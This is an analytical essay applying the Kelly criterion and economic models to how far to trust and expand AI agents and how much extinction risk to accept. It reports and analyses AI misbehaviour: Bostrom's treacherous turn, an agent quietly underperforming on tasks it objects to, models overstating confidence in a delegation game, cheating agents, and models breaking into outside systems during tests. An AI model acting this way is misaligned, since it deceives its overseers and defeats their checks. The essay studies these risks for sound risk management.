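The hardest case for the Kelly formula is a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent is like this. On small tasks, such an agent is exactly as reliable as an ordinary one, so both are equally likely to complete 10,000 small tasks without a failure. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, so after 10,000 clean runs the organisation should still think there is a 2% chance that its agent is the dangerous kind.

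Based on the track record, the simple rule gives an estimated failure rate of 1/10,002 and a stake of 99% of the bankroll. But if the dangerous kind of system always fails once a large amount is at stake, the chance of failure on the next large task is about 2.01%, twice the break-even rate, so the right stake is zero. The table shows the stake for other starting beliefs.

| Chance that the agent behaves well only at low stakes | Failure rate on the next large task | Stake after 10,000 clean small tasks |
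|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 0.51% | 48% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0 |
| 2% | 2.01% | 0 |

This calculation treats the next large task as a single bet and leaves out what the organisation would learn from it. Staking 10% of the bankroll once, as a trial, lowers the logarithm of the bankroll by about 0.0011 on average. If a success proved that the agent was safe at that stake, two more tasks of the same size would make up for this loss. The trial is therefore well worth running if the dangerous kind of agent betrays its user at the first opportunity, but worth much less if the agent can wait for a bigger one.

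Economists have studied the same problem with human partners. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes an adviser who has information that someone else needs for a series of decisions, some more important than others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the decisions to go well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The other person learns after each decision whether the advice was true, and a single lie destroys the adviser's credibility. An enemy therefore gives honest advice for a while to build trust, then lies when a decision is important enough. Honest advice on a small matter is evidence of friendship only to the extent that an enemy might have lied about it.

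A simplified version shows when gradual increases in scope help. Suppose a hostile agent gains an amount S by betraying its user at a stake of S, and gains nothing afterwards. It values a gain one stage later at δ times the same gain now, where δ is at most one and also reflects the chance that someone replaces the agent in the meantime. If the stake grows by a factor g at each stage, waiting one stage is worth δgS. The agent betrays its user now, rather than at the next stage, if

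g < 1/δ

With δ = 0.9, an organisation that raises the stake by 10% per stage exposes the hostile agent early, while the loss is still small. If it doubles the stake at each stage, the agent keeps waiting. A perfectly patient agent, with δ = 1, waits as long as the stake is rising, however slowly.

Joel Watson reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, two partners are each unsure whether the other wants lasting cooperation or a chance to betray. They begin with a small joint project and enlarge it over time. A small start limits what a bad partner can take, and slow growth gives that partner less reason to wait before betraying. Partners who want a lasting relationship tolerate the slow start because of what comes later. Two good partners who start small enough can therefore establish cooperation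 even if each begins with a low opinion of the other.

In both economists' models, bad partners have a reason not to wait for ever. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent that loses very little by waiting. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers behaves well while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or change it. When it is strong enough to resist them, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". A friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both behave well in a test, so passing the test does little to tell them apart.

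Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that involves no deception. An AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor might do useful work for years, then become clever enough to discover that it can achieve the same goal by interfering with the sponsor's brain. This version is more plausible for current systems because it does not require long-term planning. But small increases in scope do not reliably expose it either, because the AI does nothing wrong until it discovers the new method.

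### How conduct varies with context

Recent evidence shows that models behave differently in different contexts, but not that they wait for higher stakes before misbehaving. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted than when working alone.

An agent might also put less effort into work it objects to, without telling anyone. Suppose it fails at 1% of the tasks it objects to and 0.5% of all others. This is not a treacherous turn, because the agent is responding to the purpose of the work rather than the amount at stake. But an organisation that had measured the agent only on the other tasks would stake 49.5% of the bankroll on a task of either kind, although the right stake for tasks the agent objects to is zero.

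Anthropic found that in the four earlier incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, the models only tried to solve the exercises. That is some evidence against a hidden long-term plan in those cases. In its risk report, the company also distinguishes misalignment that appears across many kinds of situations from misalignment that depends on a particular context. It judges the expected harm from unknown cases of the second kind to be low, but with less confidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position from which it could gain a great deal. Tests might then miss the cases that matter most.

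An agent can also misreport its chances of success on a particular task. An organisation can stake much more on an agent that identifies its own risky tasks, as the discussion of predictable failures showed, but only if the agent reports what it knows. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident agent failed, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. She also learns nothing about the agent from tasks she keeps for herself, so an agent that expects to fail can hide a weakness by admitting low confidence and losing the job.

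They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. The user cannot recover most of that loss by interpreting the reports more carefully, because they no longer contain the information she needs. The game rewards exaggeration, so the result does not show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work.

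The effect on a Kelly stake could be large. The earlier agent has a failure rate of 0.1% on nine tenths of its tasks and 8.1% on the rest. If it passes off 56% of the risky tasks as safe, the tasks it recommends have a failure rate of about 0.57%, and the right stake is 43% of the bankroll. An organisation that believed the agent's reports would stake 89.9% and lose about 0.4% of the bankroll per task.

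### Warnings that have not yet come true

A long clean record makes people who warned against extending scope look foolish. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), the essayist Scott Alexander defends them with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that a warning about an unknown threshold is not a failed prediction just because the threshold turns out to be higher. He makes the same argument against people who dismiss concerns about each larger AI model because the previous one was harmless.

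One objection is that a doctor who reasons like this can never be proved wrong. If the patient kept surviving, however large the dose, the doctor should eventually admit that the drug is harmless. The doctor and the objector can both be partly right. Suppose the doctor starts with a 50% chance that the drug is harmless, and otherwise thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to come at any of ten planned increases. The first increase carries a 5% risk of death. After the patient survives nine increases, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen to 91%, but the risk of death from the tenth has also risen, to 9%.

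A different prior leads to the opposite advice. Suppose the first increase has a 25% chance of being the fatal one, and each later increase is half as likely to be fatal as the one before. After nine safe increases, the risk of the tenth is about 0.1%. If dangerous thresholds tend to come early, then, a clean record justifies a bolder next step. Nobody knows how these thresholds are distributed for AI systems, but people who warn about them can at least state in advance which results would change their minds.

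### Does success make the first failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that early success may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would break a few bones falling from four feet but could die falling from higher up.

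The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them does not make them more dangerous over time.

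Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Others want to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for a climber. A third group points to benefits and lessons that outweigh the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimists that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas causing damage does not. They add that even if AI strengthened protection and danger equally, random fluctuations would sometimes make the danger greater than the protection, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

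An organisation that raises an agent's stake after each clean run increases the loss from the agent's first failure. In the running example with the uniform prior, an agent that fails in 0.5% of tasks has an even chance of failing by its 139th run, when the stake is 28% of the bankroll. An agent that fails in 0.1% of tasks has an even chance of failing by its 693rd run, when the stake is 85%. The more reliable agent therefore tends to lose about three times as large a share of the bankroll when it first fails.

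But the more reliable agent also earns more before it fails. By its 693rd run it has multiplied the bankroll about 53 times, and after losing 85% of that, the organisation still has nearly eight times what it started with. With the less reliable agent, a failure on the 139th run leaves about three quarters of the starting bankroll. So if an organisation can survive the loss, the size of the first failure is a poor measure of whether safety was worthwhile. The climbing argument is much stronger if the failure leaves the organisation with nothing.

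### Gradual failures and evidence from inside the system

The strength of these objections depends partly on how abruptly failures appear. Many drugs cause side effects well below the fatal dose, and an AI agent might also behave slightly worse with each increase in scope. Suppose its failure rate is proportional to the share of the bankroll at stake, reaching 2% when the whole bankroll is at stake. The best stake is then about 21%, and the agent fails in about 0.42% of tasks. Applied to that rate, the ordinary formula, which treats the failure rate as fixed, would give a stake of 58%.

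The organisation can discover this relationship by raising the stake in small steps and recording the failure rate at each one. This takes patience, because an agent exposed to 5% of the bankroll would fail only once in a thousand tasks. But the early failures do little damage, and they show that the formula is wrong to assume a constant failure rate. The misconduct in the UK tests also appeared before anyone had given the model wide authority. Such early failures reduce the worry about models that misbehave openly, but they are weaker evidence about a model that can hide its intentions.

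If a system might be waiting for high stakes before it misbehaves, the organisation needs evidence other than its conduct. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might reveal a conditional intention that the model has never acted on. Suppose a test detects 80% of agents that behave well only at low stakes and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary agents. If the agent in the 2% example passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.43%, and the stake rises to 56% from zero, where 10,000 clean runs had left it.

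The test's accuracy is hard to measure. Researchers can train models to have hidden faults and check whether their methods find them, and Anthropic's risk report draws on experience with deliberately corrupted training. But faults that arise naturally may look different. If the test catches only half of the dangerous agents, an agent that passes has a 1.06% chance of being dangerous, and the right stake is still zero.

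Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it. This would help an organisation setting a stake to measure how often a test misses a dangerous agent, rather than guess.

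## Risks that cannot be repeated or recovered from

An organisation that loses half its bankroll can carry on with the other half. But Scott Alexander's essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) considers technologies whose failure would leave no survivors.

He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. He argued that they drove up its cost, which forced greater reliance on fossil fuels and helped to cause today's climate crisis. He concluded that detailed predictions about AI, whether of utopia or doom, deserve suspicion.

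Alexander agrees that technology in general is a great bet. But he argues that nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. He illustrates this with a coin that wins 75% of the time. At even money, the Kelly stake is half the bankroll, and a gambler who bets that fraction on each of ten flips has a median bankroll of about 6.4 times the starting sum. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a higher average, about 58 times the starting sum, but only a 5.6% chance of having any money left.

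Alexander then compares ten technologies like nuclear power with ten like AI, giving each an even chance of going well or badly. If about half of the first group fail, people suffer some accidents and enjoy the benefits of the rest. In the second group, a single failure kills everyone, so the chance of surviving all ten is one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The even odds are an illustration, and some readers thought that by choosing them he assumed what he needed to prove. If each technology instead had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all ten would be 82%.

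### Objections from Alexander's readers

One reader of Astral Codex Ten thinks the Kelly criterion supports gradual AI development rather than a ban. The reader sees AI research as a series of separate bets, such as the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A bettor who follows the criterion stakes more after successes and less after failures.

This is a good reply if each project's possible loss is limited. If Stockfish had failed, its makers would have lost some time. But a series of ever more capable systems may eventually include one that could destroy everything, even if the earlier bets were small. Dividing a dangerous project into ten steps that each carry a tenth of the risk helps only if the developer learns enough along the way to stop or to make the later steps safer.

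Another reader argues that refusing a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet, because a society can pursue a technology to many degrees but can only refuse it completely. In Kelly's terms, refusing means staking nothing, which leaves the bankroll unchanged. The society gives up the possible gain, but it can usually change its mind a year later.

The reader's argument is stronger if something else could destroy the bankroll in the meantime. Aaronson's position in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* depends partly on this. He puts the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it does so in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He therefore favours continuing, with "extreme caution". Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century without AI. If AI adds a separate 2% risk but reduces the other risk to 7%, the chance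 of survival rises from 90% to 91.1%, so somebody who cared only about survival would develop it.

A single company or country may not be able to reduce the stake to zero. One reader points out that, unlike a gambler who leaves a casino, a developer who stops building AI is still affected by what others build.

Several readers also objected that the Kelly criterion presupposes logarithmic utility. Alexander had assumed for the sake of argument that every extra dollar is worth the same, and someone with that preference should stake everything on a favourable coin. The choice of utility function affects only the size of the stake when losses are limited, but it determines whether to bet at all when a loss could be total. The table gives the highest chance of ruin that different people would accept in a gamble that otherwise multiplies their wealth. Tom, Dick and Harriet are the investors from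 Samuelson's letters.

| Utility of wealth w | If success doubles wealth | If success multiplies it by ten | If success multiplies it by a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (every dollar worth the same) | 50% | 90% | 99.9999% |
| √w (Tom) | 29% | 68% | 99.9% |
| ln w (Dick) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/w (Harriet) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The logarithm of zero

Dick refuses because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a gamble multiplies the bankroll by G but has a chance ε of leaving nothing, the expected change in its logarithm is

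(1 − ε) ln G + ε ln 0

If an action has probability ε of total loss and otherwise yields a gain G, its expected log wealth is minus infinity for any ε above zero and any finite G. The Kelly criterion therefore forbids every risk of total loss and gives all such risks the same score. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin that comes with a cure for every disease scores no better than a 99% chance of ruin that comes with a trivial benefit.

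Alexander concedes that every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world. Doing nothing has one too, since an asteroid could hit the Earth. If the Kelly criterion is applied literally to civilisation, every choice therefore scores minus infinity, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing any.

The Kelly criterion also treats complete ruin very differently from near-ruin. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of destroying all but a thousandth of the bankroll. A bettor with logarithmic utility would accept it if the other 99% of outcomes brought a gain of just over 7%. If the disaster left only a billionth, a gain of just over 23% would be enough. These gains are surprisingly small for such disasters, yet no finite gain would be enough if the disaster left nothing at all. Nobody can say what a billionth of a civilisation would be, so the criterion can't be usefully applied to catastrophes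 on that scale.

An organisation can avoid the problem by first setting a separate limit on the total probability of ruin, then using the Kelly formula to size the risks whose losses it could survive. The limit has to cover every stage of the work together, because small risks accumulate.

### How small risks add up

A 1% risk of ruin at each of 100 stages leaves a 37% chance of surviving them all. After 1,000 stages the chance is about 0.004%. AI agents can go through stages quickly. If an organisation's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the organisation, the chance of ruin within a year is 31%.

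In general, if the risks at successive stages are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and they are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Over an endless series of stages, the chance of survival stays above zero only if the sum of the risks is finite. Suppose the first stage has a 1% risk and each later stage has half the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If the risks fall more slowly, as 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, their sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain, even though the risks approach zero.

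"Eventually" can be a very long time. In this last example, the chance of surviving a million stages is still 87%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar point about human extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes extinction certain, but at 0.01% a year humanity could expect to last another 10,000 years. People deciding what to do this century need to know how large the risk is, as well as whether it ever goes away.

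It is also hard to show that the risks are falling. After ten halvings, a 1% risk is about 0.001%. Under the uniform prior, an organisation would need about 100,000 trials without a failure to estimate a rate that low, each of which would have exposed it to ruin. The records of an organisation that still exists also never include its own ruin. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as barriers that limit the damage, tests in which failure is harmless, or an understanding of how the system works.

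In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to risks of irreversible global harm. They reason that a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined, even if each one looks reasonable by itself. They would therefore require anyone who wants to go ahead with such an activity to prove that it is safe. They limit this rule to harm that can spread worldwide, which they think includes harm from genetically modified crops but not from nuclear power, where the damage is more limited. One of Alexander's readers notes that Taleb's books also put avoiding ruin ahead of the probabilities of payoffs, especially when a whole community or environment is at risk.

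The argument is strongest when a society takes the same kind of risk repeatedly and the risk does not fall over time. It does not show that a single 1% risk is unacceptable, particularly if taking it would remove a larger one. A society that refuses a technology because small risks accumulate also has to count the risks that accumulate without that technology.

### Betting beyond Kelly

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the opposite extreme and argued that a donor should maximise the average amount of money and ignore the risk. He planned to give his own money away, and he thought problems such as tropical disease and nuclear war were so expensive that even a billionaire's second billion would do as much good as the first.

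In tweets in 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but he would have bet about $50,000. If he could repeat the bet, his money would still grow if he staked half of it each time, but at well under half the maximum rate. Growth would fall to zero at a stake of about 62%. But if every dollar is worth the same to the bettor, the right stake is the full $100,000, which leaves him with nothing nine times out of ten.

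In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wondered whether the two Earths would really be separate and how anyone could know the odds, but otherwise accepted the hypothetical. After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is 1.22, up from one at the start. But the chance that any Earth remains is one in 840, and the whole average comes from that case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

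Constantin argues in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried was wrong even by his own standards. The first million dollars given to a charity usually does more good than the tenth, because the charity pays for its best projects first. Her other argument, that the Kelly criterion follows from repeated betting alone, is weaker, because Samuelson's objection implies that repetition gives someone who values every dollar equally no reason to bet less.

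*Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. The fraud does not settle the argument about bet sizes, but Constantin thinks FTX took the kind of risks its founder advocated. For example, it borrowed money against its own digital token, which could collapse the arrangement if the token's price fell.

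### Putting a price on extinction

Economists have looked for a position between Kelly's infinite penalty and Bankman-Fried's indifference to risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Running it for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the probability of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the risk of extinction per year. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

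Jones gives death a utility of zero and estimates the value of being alive from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. These payments imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. Jones treats extinction as the end of a life of finite value, so the loss is finite. With logarithmic utility, the loss would be infinite if extinction were instead treated as people living on and consuming nothing.

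The society should keep running the AI until the extra growth from another year no longer makes up for the extra risk. If v is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption, that happens when

v = g/δ

Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction. The society should then stop when the value of life, v, reaches g/δ, which is 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises by one each time the logarithm of consumption does. For v to rise from its starting value of 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. By then, the chance that everyone has died is one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and the society should never start because v is already higher.

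The answer also depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for Harriet's. When the coefficient is above 1, utility has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, so there is less reason to gamble a life that is already good. The table applies Jones's equation to several levels of annual risk, of which he calculated only the 1% and 2% cases himself.

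| Annual risk | Logarithmic utility: years of use | Total risk accepted | Risk aversion of 2: years of use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, making the AI safer raises the total risk that the society accepts, because the society runs the AI for much longer. At an annual risk of 0.5%, it keeps the AI running until people consume over a million times as much as they do today. Few people would consider this sensible, which is a reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes how much anyone values such large gains.

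Jones also considers the one-time risk a society takes when it adopts AI. He assumes that success either permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. He calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
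| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Cautious people value this far more than unlimited wealth, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

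He calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and doesn't claim to know whether to stop AI. His model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also ends every future generation, and they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

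Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions with a similar model. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% after an AI takes over the world's main decisions. If growth would be 30% and people discount the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility. It falls to 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

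Much of this caution comes from the units in which they measure consumption. Their figures correspond to a starting level about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With a risk aversion of 2, people today would already have 99.998% of the highest possible utility, leaving almost nothing to gain from AI. A year of life would also be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of six. Choosing the starting level to match his estimate raises the acceptable risks to 59%, 16% and 8%. This second set of figures is more consistent with the choices people make about their own lives, though neither set establishes how much risk a government should take.

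Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes everybody rich but is certain to destroy humanity later. With a risk aversion of 1.5, accepting this AI is worthwhile only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility, the minimum is 42 years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads, rather than society as a whole, to make the decision, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks. Jones has the same concern about the entrepreneurs who build AI, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* In his first model, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 shortens the best period of use from 40 years to 4.5, so the result depends heavily on whose preferences count.

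### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, who made the treacherous turn famous, has since emphasised the harm of going too slowly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if nobody operates. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

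In his simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk x below 97% is acceptable under this calculation. The limit is so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

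Waiting is usually also an option, and safety research might reduce the risk during the delay. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually only a few years. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and when safety improves very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. Discounting the future generally makes the best delay longer, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

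Bostrom's results apply only to people who are already alive, and he warns in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis leaves out important factors. He cites a model by Binder (2021) in which the goal is instead the survival of humanity. In that model, the only reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first.

The difference is large. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives the best delay for each goal, calculated from Bostrom's lifespans. For the survival of humanity, the calculation includes a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes until a successful launch removes that risk.

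| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Longest average life for people alive today | Best chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Wait about 170 years |
| 10% | Wait about 9 years | Wait about 38 years |
| 50% | Wait about 4 years | Wait about 8 years |

If the risk that an AI system kills everyone falls by 10% a year, the people alive today do best to launch it while the risk is still 19%, but for the survival of humanity it is better to wait until the risk is below 1%. The best stake differs because the bankroll differs. People alive today are betting their own remaining years, which are running out anyway, while humanity's bankroll includes everybody who might ever be born.

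For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends building highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Despite these qualifications, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

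A developer can limit an AI system's scope by developing its capabilities early but delaying its permissions. This pause reduces the risk of ruin only if the system cannot cause ruin before it is deployed. The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's security tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, so a developer who plans to pause before deployment needs much stronger barriers than those tests had.

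## How fast to expand when others bear part of the loss

Kelly's gambler stakes only his own money, and he can stake less on the next bet. But when a developer extends an AI system's scope, customers or strangers may bear much of the loss if the system fails, and the developer may be unable to withdraw it once thousands of firms have built their work around it.

### Losses that fall on others

Suppose the developer of the agent in the running example, where b = 0.01, has a bankroll of $10 million, keeps all the gains and pays only a share a of each loss. Thorp's formula for bets that lose a units per unit staked then gives the best exposure, as a multiple of the developer's bankroll:

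p/a − q/b

| Failure rate | Developer pays the whole loss | Developer pays half | Developer pays a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4.95 million | $14.9 million | $94.5 million |
| 0.9% | $0.91 million | $10.8 million | $90.1 million |
| 1.5% | 0 | $4.7 million | $83.5 million |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | $45 million |

The first column also shows what society would choose if it had the same $10 million to lose. A country could absorb larger losses, so at a failure rate of 0.5% it might accept a larger exposure. At 1.5%, the average loss exceeds the average gain, so no bankroll is large enough to make the bet worthwhile. At that rate, the developer that pays half of any loss still exposes $4.7 million. It makes about $11,000 per task on average, while other people lose about $35,000.

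Making the developer pay for all the harm would remove this gap if everybody agreed on the failure rate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) prove in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that charging for actual damage fails when developers are more optimistic than society. If the developer in the example believes the failure rate is 0.5% and the regulator believes it is 1%, the developer would still expose $4.95 million under full liability, while the regulator would want no exposure. The regulator would have to charge about twice the harm to reduce that exposure to zero. Chen et al. also find that liability above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy in AI products. They add that extreme risks make full liability impractical, and that direct limits on such risks can work better.

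A regulator could instead tax each release in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes. An optimistic developer should pay more, so developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

### Betting against a rival

Competition can push stakes up even when each developer bears its own losses. Suppose two gamblers bet once on the same 60% coin, and each cares only about finishing richer than the other. Whoever stakes more finishes ahead if the coin lands heads. A stake of 21% therefore beats the Kelly stake of 20% six times out of ten, 22% beats 21%, and so on until both gamblers stake everything.

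*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 1980) removes this pressure with the game mentioned earlier, in which each player may first swap their dollar for a gamble worth a dollar on average. The best strategy is to swap it for a random sum, equally likely to be anything from zero to two dollars, and then stake the Kelly fraction of that sum.

The proof depends on a property of the Kelly bet. If a rival stakes a fraction f on the 60% coin, the rival's money as a multiple of the Kelly bettor's averages

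0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8 = 1

whatever f is. In general, no bet makes this average exceed one. Once the Kelly bettor has randomised the starting dollar, a rival whose multiple is m wins with a probability of at most m/2, so the rival's overall chance of winning is at most a half.

*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) extended the result to many rounds of betting and to any contest scored by the ratio of the final fortunes. The opening gamble depends on the scoring, but the investments after it always follow the Kelly criterion.

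A player who starts behind should make a much riskier opening gamble. With $1 against an opponent's $2, the player should accept a 50% chance of losing everything at once and a 50% chance of getting a random sum between zero and $4. This gives a 25% chance of winning. The risk makes sense only because finishing with nothing counts the same as losing narrowly.

An AI developer cannot swap its bankroll for a fair gamble, although a risky release might serve a similar purpose for one that has fallen behind. Without the swap, developers are again under pressure to stake more than their rivals. In the running example at a failure rate of 0.5%, if two developers use equally reliable agents on the same tasks, the one that exposes more stays ahead until the first failure, which is more likely than not to come after the 138th task. If customers or investors pick a winner before then, a developer that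 wants to be ahead has reason to choose the larger stake, even though the Kelly bettor would win a long race. Harm to anyone else also has no effect on which developer is ahead.

### Learning by waiting

When a step is irreversible, waiting has value because bad news may arrive before anyone takes it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger simply because time passes without a disaster. A sector should switch once

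gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the adopting sectors would be stuck. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best plan adopts the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and reaches all of them after about 40 years.

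That estimate assumes the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. More capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when growth is high, a short delay loses little of the total future benefit. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

These long delays depend on some strong assumptions. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting does little harm in the early years. It also assumes that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. But the caution does not come from a dislike of risk, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume a planner who cares only about averages.

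Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, firms bear two of the four units of damage their sector would do, while firms in a sector that would do one unit bear all of it. Under the formula, these firms reach full adoption roughly 12 years too early in the slower-growth case and 19 years too early in the faster one. A uniform tax would delay them all but could not change their order of adoption. The order matters if the sectors most dangerous to society are profitable for the firms in them, as disinformation might be for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date.

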